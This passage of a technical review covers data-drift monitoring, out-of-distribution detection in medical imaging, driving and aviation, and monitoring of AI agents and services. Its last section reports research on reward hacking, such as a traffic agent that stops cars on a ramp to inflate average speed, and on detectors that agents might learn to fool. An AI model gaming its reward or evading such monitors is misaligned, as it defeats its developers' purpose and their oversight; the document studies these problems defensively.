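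A general-purpose model can sometimes cope without such retraining. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed half as many rewritten cyberattack requests as Google's selected probe, and OpenAI's policy-reading models can apply a new rule as soon as someone writes it. A broad instruction to flag anything dangerous might even catch harms that nobody has listed, but the tests described here don't measure that because they gave the judge a particular domain or policy.

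Specialized training still helps with known dangers. In Sharma and colleagues' chemical-weapons test, the fine-tuned classifiers were more robust than Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted to act as a classifier, even when the prompt included 32 examples. The fine-tuned classifiers also refused fewer ordinary requests and cost less to run.

Both retraining and a more specific policy depend on someone noticing the new harm first. Sharma and colleagues accept that their classifiers need other defenses alongside them, including monitoring to identify novel jailbreaks, for which they cite the 2021 research agenda. Adding examples of a new attack can help the classifiers block it more reliably, but finding those examples is a separate task.

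## Monitoring deployed models for data drift

An operator can also monitor the whole stream of inputs instead of judging each one. In the earlier example of a hospital that begins to see older patients, the diagnostic system's error rate may change even though every scan looks ordinary. Drift monitors are meant to detect such changes. They do not identify which inputs are out-of-distribution, as Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) stressed in *Failing Loudly*, which much of the later work builds on.

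### The monitoring loop

A lender that uses a model to score loan applications can check for drift by comparing a reference window, such as 10,000 applications from the training period, with a live window, such as last week's applications. The monitor computes a statistic for how much the two windows differ and raises an alarm if that statistic passes a threshold. Someone then has to find out whether a data feed broke or the applicants changed. The remedy may be to repair the feed, go back to an older model or retrain on recent data.

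A short window of live data gives quick but noisy results, while a longer one gives steadier results later. The reference window can stay fixed or move forward with time, but if it moves, the monitor can miss a slow change because each month's data resembles the previous month's.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources and finds that tools largely automate the detection of problems, but people still do much of the work of configuring monitors, investigating alarms and responding to them.

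### Four ways to compare two windows

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares one numerical column at a time. For every value z, it takes the share of entries at or below z in each window, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max |F_ref(z) − F_live(z)|, over all z

If 40% of the old applicants and 30% of the new ones are under 35, and the gap is smaller at every other age, D is 0.10. The test then gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if nothing had changed.

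The population stability index (PSI) comes from credit scoring. It sorts a column into groups and compares their shares, pᵢ in the reference window and qᵢ in the live one:

PSI = Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ) · ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

Suppose a lender's applicants fall into three groups, whose shares change from 50%, 30% and 20% to 40%, 30% and 30%. The first group contributes −0.10 × ln 0.8 = 0.022 to the population stability index (PSI), the second nothing, and the third 0.10 × ln 1.5 = 0.041, for a total of about 0.063. According to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), a PSI below 0.1 is customarily taken to mean no substantial change, and one of 0.25 or more a substantial change. The lender would therefore get no warning, although the third group's share has grown by half.

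Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares many columns at once, or the embeddings of images and texts. It uses a kernel κ, a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

MMD² = average κ(old, old) + average κ(new, new) − 2 · average κ(old, new)

If the two windows come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If inputs have an average similarity of 0.6 within each window and 0.5 between windows, the result is 0.2. To get a p-value, the monitor pools the two windows, splits the pool at random many times, and computes the fraction of splits that give a value at least as large as the original result.

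The fourth method trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) described this simple idea as relatively unexplored. If nothing has changed, the classifier should be right about 50% of the time on held-out inputs, half of them old and half new. If it is right on 540 out of 1,000, the chance of doing that well by guessing is below 1%. An investigator can then start with the inputs that the classifier most confidently classifies as new.

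### Significance, size and repeated tests

With enough data, a significance test flags changes too small to matter. Suppose each window has a million applications, and the share of applicants under 35 rises from 30.0% to 30.2%. The KS test at the usual 5% level flags any gap above about 0.19 percentage points, including this one. The PSI for the two age groups is only about 0.00002.

The PSI can raise false alarms on small windows because its fixed thresholds ignore sample size. With ten groups, a large reference window and 50 new rows, random variation alone gives an average PSI of roughly 0.18. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with 14 columns and no drift. With a threshold of 0.2, the PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days at 50 rows a day, on 12.2 days on average at 150 rows, and on 1.6 at 200.

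Singh also gradually shifted people's ages by up to 20 years. The KS test detected the strongest shifts on up to 90% of the drift days, while MMD with default settings detected almost nothing. A single statistic computed over all columns can miss a change in one of them.

Testing columns separately also produces false alarms. With 100 independent columns tested daily at the 5% level, an operator would get five false alarms a day on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of columns, which keeps the daily chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, or about 18 days a year. The stricter threshold also makes real changes harder to detect. Singh's text reports this trade-off, but the detailed results list identical false alarms with and without the correction. They also show at most 0.4 false-alarm days in 30 for the KS test, although even a single exact test a day at the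 5% level should average 1.5. The PSI result is more convincing because problems at small sample sizes are expected from the arithmetic.

### *Failing Loudly*

Images have too many pixels for these tests to work well directly, so Rabanser and colleagues compared ways of reducing each image to a few numbers. They altered sets of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs by adding noise, rotating images or removing part of a class, among other changes. They varied the strength of the changes and the share of images affected. The table shows the percentage of simulated shifts that each of four approaches detected.

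| What the monitor compared | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, with a KS test for each | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| A classifier's class probabilities, with a KS test for each | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Features from an untrained network, with MMD | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Old and new images, with a classifier trained to separate them | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The second approach, black box shift detection, performed best overall. It suits operators because it uses the classifier they already have and needs no labels for the new images. But when only 10% of the images had changed, it detected 25% of shifts with 100 images and 54% with 1,000. Rabanser and colleagues suggested that outlier detection might work better when few images have changed.

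The tests also flagged harmless differences. For one dataset of objects photographed on a turntable, half of the rotation served as the reference and the other half as new data. The tests detected the change, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. The tests even flagged the official split of the handwritten digits into training and test images, apparently because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

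*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) found that monitoring a model's outputs and monitoring its features miss different kinds of shift. In its tests, output monitoring detected fewer than 5% of changes in the balance of men and women in chest X-rays. Feature monitoring detected fewer than half of the changes in how common a disease was. Combining the two detected nearly every kind of shift more than 80% of the time with 1,000 images, at a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

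### Chest X-rays during the first COVID-19 wave

The COVID-19 pandemic provided a real shift with a known date. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Ontario. They monitored the AUROC of a classifier for 14 conditions, and separately applied MMD to image features combined with the classifier's outputs. Each comparison used 500 images from one 30-day period and 500 from an earlier one.

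The drift monitor detected the arrival of COVID-19, after a delay, and the end of the first wave. The second alarm makes sense because the reference window moved forward in time, so images from the pandemic had become the baseline. The AUROC stayed roughly level throughout, so an operator who tracked only performance would not have noticed that the hospital was imaging many patients with a new disease and fewer with other complaints.

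The stable AUROC does not establish that the classifier was safe to use. COVID-19 was not one of its 14 conditions, so the score could not measure whether it recognized the disease. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift can affect such labels too. However, the changes were obvious to radiologists, so the hospital would have learned little from this alarm. The p-values were also not corrected for repeated testing.

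Artificial changes were often harder to detect. Kore and colleagues replaced part of a representative sample with images of men only. With 500 images in each window, the test never came close to significance, even when these extra images made up half the new sample. With 4,000 images, it became significant when they made up 40%. A small hospital could need months to collect that many X-rays. Sensitivity also varied by age group. An extra 5% of patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but for patients over 65 it took an extra 30%.

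Kore and colleagues also describe how drift monitoring can help when labels are available, by showing when the labelled sample no longer matches the hospital's patients. Suppose a model is right for 90% of men and 80% of women, and staff check a monthly sample of 90 men and 10 women. They will measure an accuracy of 89%. If the hospital's patients become 90% women, the model's true accuracy falls to 81%, but staff will still measure 89% until someone changes the mix of the sample.

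### What engineers do with the alarms

In *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study of 18 machine-learning engineers, false alarms were the most commonly discussed problem. One engineer estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action and said that people typically ignored most of them. Another said that drift metrics helped explain a drop in performance afterwards but probably could not have prevented it. None of the engineers had found thresholds that worked well.

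Slow, natural drift worried the practitioners surprisingly little. Many retrained their models often, in some cases daily, whether or not a monitor had raised an alarm. They had more trouble with missing or corrupted data, which could make performance drop sharply. Late labels were also more of a problem than drift, and one practitioner waited at least two weeks to learn how well a model was doing.

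*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 practitioners, 77% of whom monitored their systems. An earlier survey of 188 practitioners found that most deployed models had no monitoring. The difference may reflect who chose to answer. Respondents to the newer survey complained of false alarms and difficulty setting thresholds, and 40% said that finding and fixing a problem took from three days to more than a week.

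Few published evaluations would help a team choose a better monitor. In a 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues found 78 sources that presented a monitoring method or tool. Of these, 45 had no formal evaluation, and only nine tested the method or tool in live production.

### What the tools compute by default

Evidently AI's open-source monitoring library has different defaults for small and large datasets, according to its documentation. With up to 1,000 reference rows, it applies the KS test to numerical columns and a chi-squared test, which compares counts, to categorical ones. Above 1,000 rows, it uses distance measures instead of p-values, to avoid alarms about tiny changes in millions of rows, and raises an alarm when the distance reaches 0.1. The default for numerical columns is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which values would have to move to turn one distribution into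 the other, scaled to the column's spread.

By default, these drift tests do not detect an increase in a column's empty values. The interviews suggest that operators should add a separate test for this, as Evidently AI recommends.

WhyLabs gives a rule of thumb that a model should ideally be retrained when the PSI reaches 0.2 or 0.25. The DataEval library offers a KS test for each feature, with a correction for multiple tests. For embeddings, one of its detectors measures the Wasserstein distance in each dimension and flags drift if any of these distances exceeds 1.4 times the distance between the training and validation data. Because an embedding may have a thousand dimensions and any one of them can trigger an alarm, alarms could be frequent if the windows are small.

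*Open-Source Drift Detection Tools in Action* (2024) compared three open-source tools on two practical cases. According to the summary in *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (2025), Evidently AI's library was best at general drift detection, while NannyML was better at identifying when a shift occurred and estimating its effect on accuracy.

To detect drift in text, such as prompts to a language model, Evidently AI trains a classifier to tell new texts from old ones and lists the words that distinguish them. It also uses a classifier for embeddings by default, but offers alternatives such as MMD. With more than 1,000 texts, the default alarm threshold is an AUROC of 55%. If a share s of the new texts is perfectly recognizable as new and the rest are indistinguishable from the old ones, the best possible AUROC is 50% + s/2. At least 10% of the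 new texts must therefore be of an unfamiliar kind to trigger an alarm. In the example of 100 hazardous inputs in a million, the AUROC would be at most 50.005%. This monitor could detect a change in what most customers ask about, but not a new form of misuse by a few of them.

### Older statistics or OOD research?

Most of these defaults come from older statistics. The KS test dates from the 1930s, and banks used the PSI long before neural networks were used to compute OOD scores. Evidently AI credits its text method to *Failing Loudly*, but that paper also took its tests from older statistics. It discussed the OOD detectors of Hendrycks and Gimpel and their successors as related work on single inputs.

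Drift monitoring and OOD detection both use a trained network's outputs and features, and researchers have begun to test their methods side by side. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of harmful shifts in models for tabular data, includes the softmax score, Mahalanobis distance and ViM among its baselines, along with MMD and black box shift detection. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) covers both tests on windows and scores for individual images. These are research comparisons, however, and the documented defaults of Evidently AI's library include no OOD score.

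### Drift without harm, and harm without drift

The main objection to drift monitoring is that a change in the inputs does not necessarily reduce accuracy. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, constructed an example with two chest X-ray classifiers. They shifted the images' features only in directions that do not affect the last layer, so the outputs stayed the same to within rounding error. A monitor on the features raised an alarm in all six trials, while a monitor on the outputs raised none.

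They then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. The average change in the predicted probabilities best predicted increases in the Brier score, which is the average squared error of those probabilities. Neither feature-based signal predicted these increases better than a simple baseline. But a feature-based signal best predicted losses of AUROC, so the best monitor depends on which kind of harm the operator wants to predict. The alterations were artificial, and both classifiers were already below the study's minimum AUROC on this dataset before any alteration.

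The size of a shift can still indicate how much a model's accuracy will drop. *TabMF* (2026) represented whole datasets as embeddings and measured the distance between the old and new data for nine prediction tasks. The distances had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the published drops in accuracy, though nine tasks are too few to establish a general rule.

Accuracy can also fall when the inputs have not changed. In a recession, loan applicants with the same incomes and debts as before may default more often. This is concept drift, a change in the relationship P(Y|X) between inputs X and correct answers Y.

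Some researchers reply to the first half of the objection by estimating accuracy directly, without new labels. One method, importance weighting, gives more weight to old labelled cases that resemble the new inputs. Suppose a model is right for 95% of patients under 65 and 80% of older ones, and the two groups made up 80% and 20% of the reference data, so its overall accuracy was 92%. If the groups are now the same size, each younger patient in the old data gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each older one 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, which gives an estimated accuracy of 87.5%.

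Other methods estimate accuracy from the model's own confidence. If its top probabilities for three patients are 90%, 80% and 60%, and those probabilities are reliable, its expected accuracy on them is their average, about 77%. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes a monitor based on disagreement between models, designed to raise an alarm when performance deteriorates rather than at every change in the data.

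These estimates depend on assumptions that cannot be confirmed from the new inputs. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), such methods commonly assume that P(Y|X) has not changed, which means assuming there is no concept drift. Confidence is also unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, as the earlier failures of softmax scores showed.

A few new labels can replace much of this guesswork. Rabanser and colleagues suggested labelling the inputs that a classifier most confidently identifies as new and checking the model's accuracy on those. In their experiments, this meant labelling only 0.1% to 1% of the inputs. This method works only if the inputs have changed, whereas a random sample can also reveal concept drift. A random sample of 200 cases would very likely reveal a fall in accuracy from 92% to 82%, whatever its cause. But the lender may have to wait a year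 to learn which of its new borrowers default.

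## Detectors in medicine, road vehicles and aircraft

A hospital or an airline mainly needs to know when a model's output is wrong, and an unfamiliar input is only a sign that it might be. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should judge a safety monitor by the errors it catches. They define a model's scope as the inputs it handles correctly, and they call flagging all other inputs out-of-model-scope detection.

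### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

If f(x) is the model's answer for the input x and Ω(x) is the right answer, the scope is

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Two networks trained on the same images share the same in-distribution data but usually have different scopes, because they make different mistakes.

One of the networks that Guérin and colleagues used classified 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 55.2% after they brightened the images by a factor of three. For 1,000 images of each kind, that gives:

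| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images (ID) | 937 | 63 |
| Brightened images (OOD) | 552 | 448 |

A perfect OOD detector would flag the whole second row and nothing else. It would catch 448 of the 511 errors, or 88%, but 552 of its 1,000 alarms would be for images the classifier got right. If the flagged images were all of unknown classes, there would be no such false alarms, because the classifier cannot label those images correctly. The detector would still miss the 63 errors on ordinary images.

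Guérin and colleagues simulated such a perfect detector on 27 OOD datasets, with two networks for each. In the 18 tests with unknown classes, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of errors. The median was even lower for altered images and adversarial attacks.

Even these figures overstate the benefit of a perfect OOD detector if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images show unknown objects. The classifier gets all 100 wrong, along with about 624 of the 9,900 ordinary images. A perfect detector would catch only 14% of these errors.

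The choice of test also affected which real detector looked best. Guérin and colleagues compared six, including the softmax score, energy and the Mahalanobis distance. A method called Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the training features and flags whatever falls outside, was clearly the best at catching errors, though it also raised more false alarms. It did not stand out at detecting OOD images. Leaving misclassified training images out of the boxes raised the average share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%.

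Testing a monitor on errors can only cover errors that somebody has already collected and labelled. Guérin and colleagues recommend adding OOD images to such tests, which helps, but whoever chooses the images still has to guess what the system will encounter.

### Medical images

Some unfamiliar inputs in medicine have nothing to do with the task. While building *CheXmask*, a collection of outlines for chest X-rays, researchers found an X-ray of a mobile phone in a public dataset. In *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness*, a chest X-ray classifier labelled a picture of a foot "No finding", which a doctor could mistake for a healthy result. The OOD check rejected the image because the top probability was 54%, below the 77% threshold. The energy score and the Mahalanobis distance also crossed their thresholds.

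A new scanner or an unfamiliar disease is harder to detect than a foot. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, tested 24 post-hoc methods on 14 datasets, arranged around three classifiers:

- The first sorts small crops of tissue images into dividing cells, lookalikes and other tissue. The unfamiliar images come from other scanners, cancer types and species.
- The second names the instrument in a frame from a gallbladder operation. The unfamiliar frames contain surgical smoke or come from other operations.
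- The third distinguishes healthy brains from those with Alzheimer's disease on one type of MRI scan. The unfamiliar scans include strokes, tumours and CT images.

The next table compares their average near-OOD AUROC, in percent, with the ImageNet-1k results that Zhang and colleagues reported in OpenOOD v1.5.

| Score | Medical images | ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|
| ViM | 80.7 | 72.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 78.6 | 55.4 |
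| Nearest neighbours | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 63.9 | 77.0 |
| ReAct | 58.7 | 77.4 |
| ASH | 57.6 | 78.2 |
| Softmax probability | 53.2 | 76.0 |
| Energy | 48.8 | 75.9 |

The ranking of these detectors on medical images is almost the reverse of their ranking on ImageNet, so the ImageNet leaderboard would have been a poor guide for a hospital choosing one. ASH, the best of them on ImageNet, was not far above chance on medical images, while the plain Mahalanobis distance rose from last place to second.

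Scores based on logits failed because the classifiers were often more confident about unfamiliar images than familiar ones. When the instrument classifier predicted "grasper", the average probability of that prediction was 79% on ordinary frames and 94% on frames from robotic kidney surgery on pigs. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that feature scores do better in medicine because the images vary less and the classifiers have fewer classes, but they leave the reasons to further research.

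A version of the Mahalanobis distance that combines several layers did far better than any method in the table. Its AUROC was 96.1%, and its miss rate was 12.0%, compared with 48.8% for ViM. But the outliers used to fit it came from the same near-OOD datasets as the test images, and Lee and Kang showed that this can inflate a score.

Gutbrod and colleagues warn that the method mostly detects changes in how the images were made. It was nearly perfect at detecting cells from another species, scanned on a different machine at a different institution, but much worse at detecting a different cell type from the same species, scanner and institution. One alarm about a new scanner would be useful to a hospital, but this detector might repeat it for every scan from that machine.

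Unlike the full-spectrum tests in OpenOOD, this benchmark counts it as correct when a detector flags images of known classes that look different from the training data. Gutbrod and colleagues argue that medical training data are often too limited to make a classifier reliable on such images, but the scores do not depend on whether the classifier was wrong. In lightly smoky frames, the smoke is often away from the instrument, so the classifier may still identify the instrument correctly. The classifiers also had F1 scores of only 74% to 82% on ordinary images, so even a perfect OOD detector would leave many errors undetected.

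### Failures of a deployed liver model

Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, tested detectors on actual failures of a model that their cancer centre in Texas already used to outline the liver on CT scans. They used 400 existing scans from the centre's own database and 100 from outside, taken at 69 sites in seven countries. Three readers scored each outline, and a majority judged that 18 of the 500 needed major editing. Most of these livers were not unusual by benchmark standards. The most common problem was that the model drew too small an outline around an enlarged left lobe.

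The best detector compares the outlines produced by the model's five networks, each trained on a different selection of the same scans. For each pair of outlines, it measures how much of the two surfaces lies within 2 millimetres of each other, and it raises an alarm when the average agreement is low. The networks already run for every scan, so the check adds little computation.

The detector caught all 18 failures. The softmax score caught nine and had an AUROC of 64% on the centre's own scans, while the energy score caught four and had an AUROC of 55% on the same scans. But 18 failures are too few to show that the detector misses none, because a detector that misses 15% of failures would still catch all 18 about 5% of the time.

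The reported rates imply about 68 false alarms, so staff would have had to check 86 scans, or one in six, to find the 18 failures. The false-alarm rate was 12% on the centre's own scans and 23% on those from outside, at the same threshold. A radiologist had reviewed another 400 scans to set that threshold and found 52 failures. Bennett and colleagues note that this review is impractical at scale and that a hospital might have to repeat it whenever the model changes.

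The study was retrospective and did not measure effects on patients. The benefit would depend on how many bad outlines staff already notice. If 36 in 1,000 outlines fail, as in this study, and staff overlook one failure in five, the alarms could prevent at most about seven unnoticed failures per 1,000 scans. A hospital could measure the actual number by showing the alarms to some staff and not to others.

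### What the FDA asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out nonbinding recommendations for AI in medical devices in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft marked as not for implementation. Its central recommendation for deployed devices, quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, is that manufacturers should generally have "a postmarket performance monitoring plan". According to MedTech Dive, this is because changes in the input data, such as different patients or disease patterns, can affect a model.

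That sentence calls for a plan to monitor performance but does not specify the method. A manufacturer might include a check on every scan, batch monitoring for drift, or a regular audit of labelled cases. For tests before approval, the FDA recommends data that generally come from different sites than the development data. This can reveal poor performance on other scanners before patients are exposed to it, which a detector used after deployment cannot do.

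FDA scientists also study detectors. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) combined OOD detection with a method from manufacturing for checking whether a measurement stays within its usual range. This research places no duty on manufacturers.

Monitoring may matter more for devices that use generative AI. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the agency's discussion paper sets no current expectations. If the FDA did this, patients would depend on monitors, and manufacturers would still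 have to demonstrate the monitors' benefit.

### Unknown obstacles on the road

A car's camera system often labels every pixel as road, car, pavement, sky or another known class. A mattress on the road fits none of them. An anomaly detector can compute an OOD score for each pixel and produce a heat map. If the network assigns an ordinary road pixel a 98% probability of being "road", but splits the probability for a mattress pixel between "road" (40%), "car" (35%) and "pavement" (25%), the mattress pixel will have a much less familiar softmax score. Pixels on the border between road and pavement may also have split probabilities, so a detector needs to avoid flagging kerbs as anomalies.

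The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) describes the main test sets. Fishyscapes (2019) combines synthetic and real scenes. SegmentMeIfYouCan (2021) has one set for anomalies anywhere in a street scene and another for obstacles on the road. Researchers still use both, for instance in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026).

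A high score on these sets means a detector marks the right pixels in recorded images, but driving also requires deciding whether to brake. A pixel-level average can hide the difference between missing the edge of a mattress, which hardly matters, and marking a false obstacle in the lane, which could cause an emergency stop in traffic.

Other systems use an object detector, which draws boxes around things and names them, followed by an OOD filter that checks each box. Wu, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* that the filter only runs once the detector has found something. If the detector misses a mattress, for example, the filter has no box to check. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) found that unknown objects resembling the known classes were easier to locate than other unknown objects, but also easier to mistake for known ones.

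Wu and colleagues found that a common test set of 1,852 images was contaminated in the same way as the OOD sets for ImageNet. Using a detector trained on more than 500 categories, they found known objects in 104 of the images. These accounted for about 13% of everything detected in the test set. Removing the faulty images lowered the miss rate by 5.6 percentage points for a detector trained on the driving dataset BDD-100K, and by 9.9 points for one trained on everyday photographs.

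The researchers also tried to prevent the errors during training. They collected about 2,000 images of things that resemble the known classes and fine-tuned the detector to treat them as background. The table shows how many objects the BDD-100K detector wrongly reported in two new test sets of 1,000 images each.

| System | Unknown objects like the known ones | Clearly different scenes |
|---|---|---|
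| Original detector | 701 | 666 |
| Original, with a nearest-neighbour filter | 363 | 371 |
| Fine-tuned detector | 133 | 85 |
| Fine-tuned, with the filter | 80 | 47 |

Fine-tuning reduced false reports more than the filter did, and accuracy on known objects fell by only about one percentage point. However, a detector that never reported anything would have a count of zero in the table, and for a vehicle, a false report may be safer than no report. The vehicle may at least brake if the original detector labels a deer as a car, but it needs another sensor to detect the deer if the fine-tuned detector treats it as background.

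A self-driving system can detect an object and still fail to avoid it, as a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, showed in 2018. An Uber test vehicle hit a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the system stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

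The changing labels were a sign that the system was not interpreting the scene reliably, and a monitor could have checked for them. An alarm might have helped the safety driver, who was looking away from the road, but it is unknown whether it would have come in time. The crash is evidence that such monitors are needed, but it does not show that they work.

### Aircraft and safety standards

In aviation, researchers have studied monitors for systems that use a camera to help an aircraft land. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) explains that runtime-monitoring guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes between monitoring the input, the output, and the model's internal representation of the situation.

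Monitoring the input means checking that the aircraft is still within the operational design domain, the conditions for which the developers declared the system fit. Some of these checks need no machine learning. For example, a clock and ordinary instruments can enforce a rule that allows landings only in daylight and above a certain visibility. Monitoring the output includes uncertainty estimates, integrity checks and OOD detection based on several models. On this account, a learned OOD detector is one way to meet part of the guidance.

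The paper proposes checking whether the network's internal representation contains the features on which its answer normally relies. If they are missing, the system should discard the answer, even if the image looks normal and the output is confident. The paper calls such an input "out-of-model-scope", a term Guérin and colleagues define differently. If the right features are present but the model still puts the runway in the wrong place, the input is out of scope by their definition and in scope by the newer one. The newer definition has a practical advantage, because a monitor can inspect features in flight but cannot check the model's answer while the correct one is unknown.

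*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which also covers landing, keeps Guérin and colleagues' definition but includes every input on which the model is acceptably accurate. This suits a system that outputs a position, because an error of a few metres may be harmless far from the runway but dangerous just above it.

Among standards for road vehicles, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a broken part, such as a camera system overlooking an unusual obstacle, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI. Compliance with a standard can show that a manufacturer considered such hazards, but showing that a detector reduces accidents would require comparing operation with and without it.

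Tests on aerial images have been more limited. *Identifying Out-of-Distribution Samples in Real-Time for Safety-Critical 2D Object Detection* (2022) used real airborne photographs, but its unknown objects were computer renderings, and the 332 in the validation set came from only three digital models. Good results on this set would be weak evidence that a detector can handle the variety of things an aircraft might encounter.

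An aircraft monitor must also avoid false alarms, because discarding the model's answer may force the crew to abandon the landing and try again. Suppose a camera takes ten images a second during the last minute of an approach. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the monitor would flag about 30 of the 600 images. Even at 0.01%, about one approach in 17 would be abandoned if a single alarm were enough and the errors were independent. Successive images are much alike, so false alarms would probably cluster in fewer approaches. The system could also wait for several alarms in a row, but this would delay a real warning, and an airliner on approach covers roughly 70 metres every second.

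## How hazards in deployed AI services and agents were discovered

A landing system's monitor can check one image at a time, but an AI agent can do harm through a long series of actions, none of which looks wrong by itself. One hope in the 2021 research agenda was that anomaly detectors would warn operators of unexpected behaviour and new kinds of misuse. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made an early attempt to measure how well detectors recognize a misbehaving agent.

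### Comparing an agent with a trusted one

Pan and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the measure its developers chose but defeats the measure's purpose. In one simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a highway and was rewarded for the average speed of traffic. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop on the ramp so that the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but also lengthened the average commute, because the cars on the ramp were stuck. In several simulations, such changes came suddenly as the networks grew, so they were hard to predict from the behaviour of smaller networks.

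The detector's task was to tell acceptable policies from problematic ones, where a policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. It had one trusted policy, which people had checked, for comparison. The detector ran the unknown policy and asked at regular intervals what the trusted policy would have done in the same situation. If P and Q are the probabilities that the two policies assign to each action a, one measure of their disagreement is

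H(P, Q) = ½ Σₐ (√P(a) − √Q(a))²

The traffic simulation has a continuous range of accelerations, so an integral replaces the sum. If the trusted policy brakes with 80% probability and accelerates with 20%, and the unknown policy does the reverse, H is 0.2. If the two policies agree exactly, H is 0. The anomaly score was either the average disagreement over the run or the range of the disagreement, which is the largest value minus the smallest.

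The table gives the AUROC for this measure and for a similar one, the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

| Task and fault in the reward | Policies (problematic) | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average H | Range of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, goals weighted wrongly | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the ramp | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed in place of commuting time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
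| Bottleneck, goals weighted wrongly | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic rules, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task, and an operator could not have known in advance which detector to use. The samples were also very small. The epidemic task had only 42 pairs of one problematic and one acceptable policy, so ranking a single pair differently changes the AUROC by 2.4 points. On the first merging task, all three detectors had a best F1 of 0.824, the same score as flagging all ten policies.

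The main difficulty is that the score measures difference from the trusted policy, and a policy that did the job better would also differ. A larger sample would not fix this. Pan and colleagues used small and medium-sized networks as trusted policies because these performed reasonably without hacking the reward. Choosing a trusted policy is harder when developers want to learn what their most capable model can do, because a weaker model would behave differently anyway. Pan and colleagues also point out that if developers train an agent to avoid the detector's alarms, the detector must be hard for the agent to fool.

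### Grouping conversations without preset categories

The operator of a public assistant has no single trusted user with whom to compare everyone else. Anthropic's Clio sorts conversations into groups and leaves analysts to look for groups they did not expect. As *Clio* (2024) explains, a language model first describes each conversation in a few respects, such as the task the user asked for. Clio converts these descriptions into embeddings and groups them by k-means, which looks for k centres that make

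Σ ‖z − μ(z)‖²

as small as possible, where z is an embedding and μ(z) the centre nearest to it. Language models then summarize the groups and help arrange them in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can go from "Writing assistance" down to help with a dark comedy. The analyst can also colour the map of groups by language or by the length of the conversation.

Analysts can use k-means to group conversations without listing the harms beforehand, and this meets a goal of the 2021 agenda. But k-means assigns every conversation to a group and does not produce an OOD score, so a new kind of misuse becomes visible only if it forms its own group and an analyst recognizes it.

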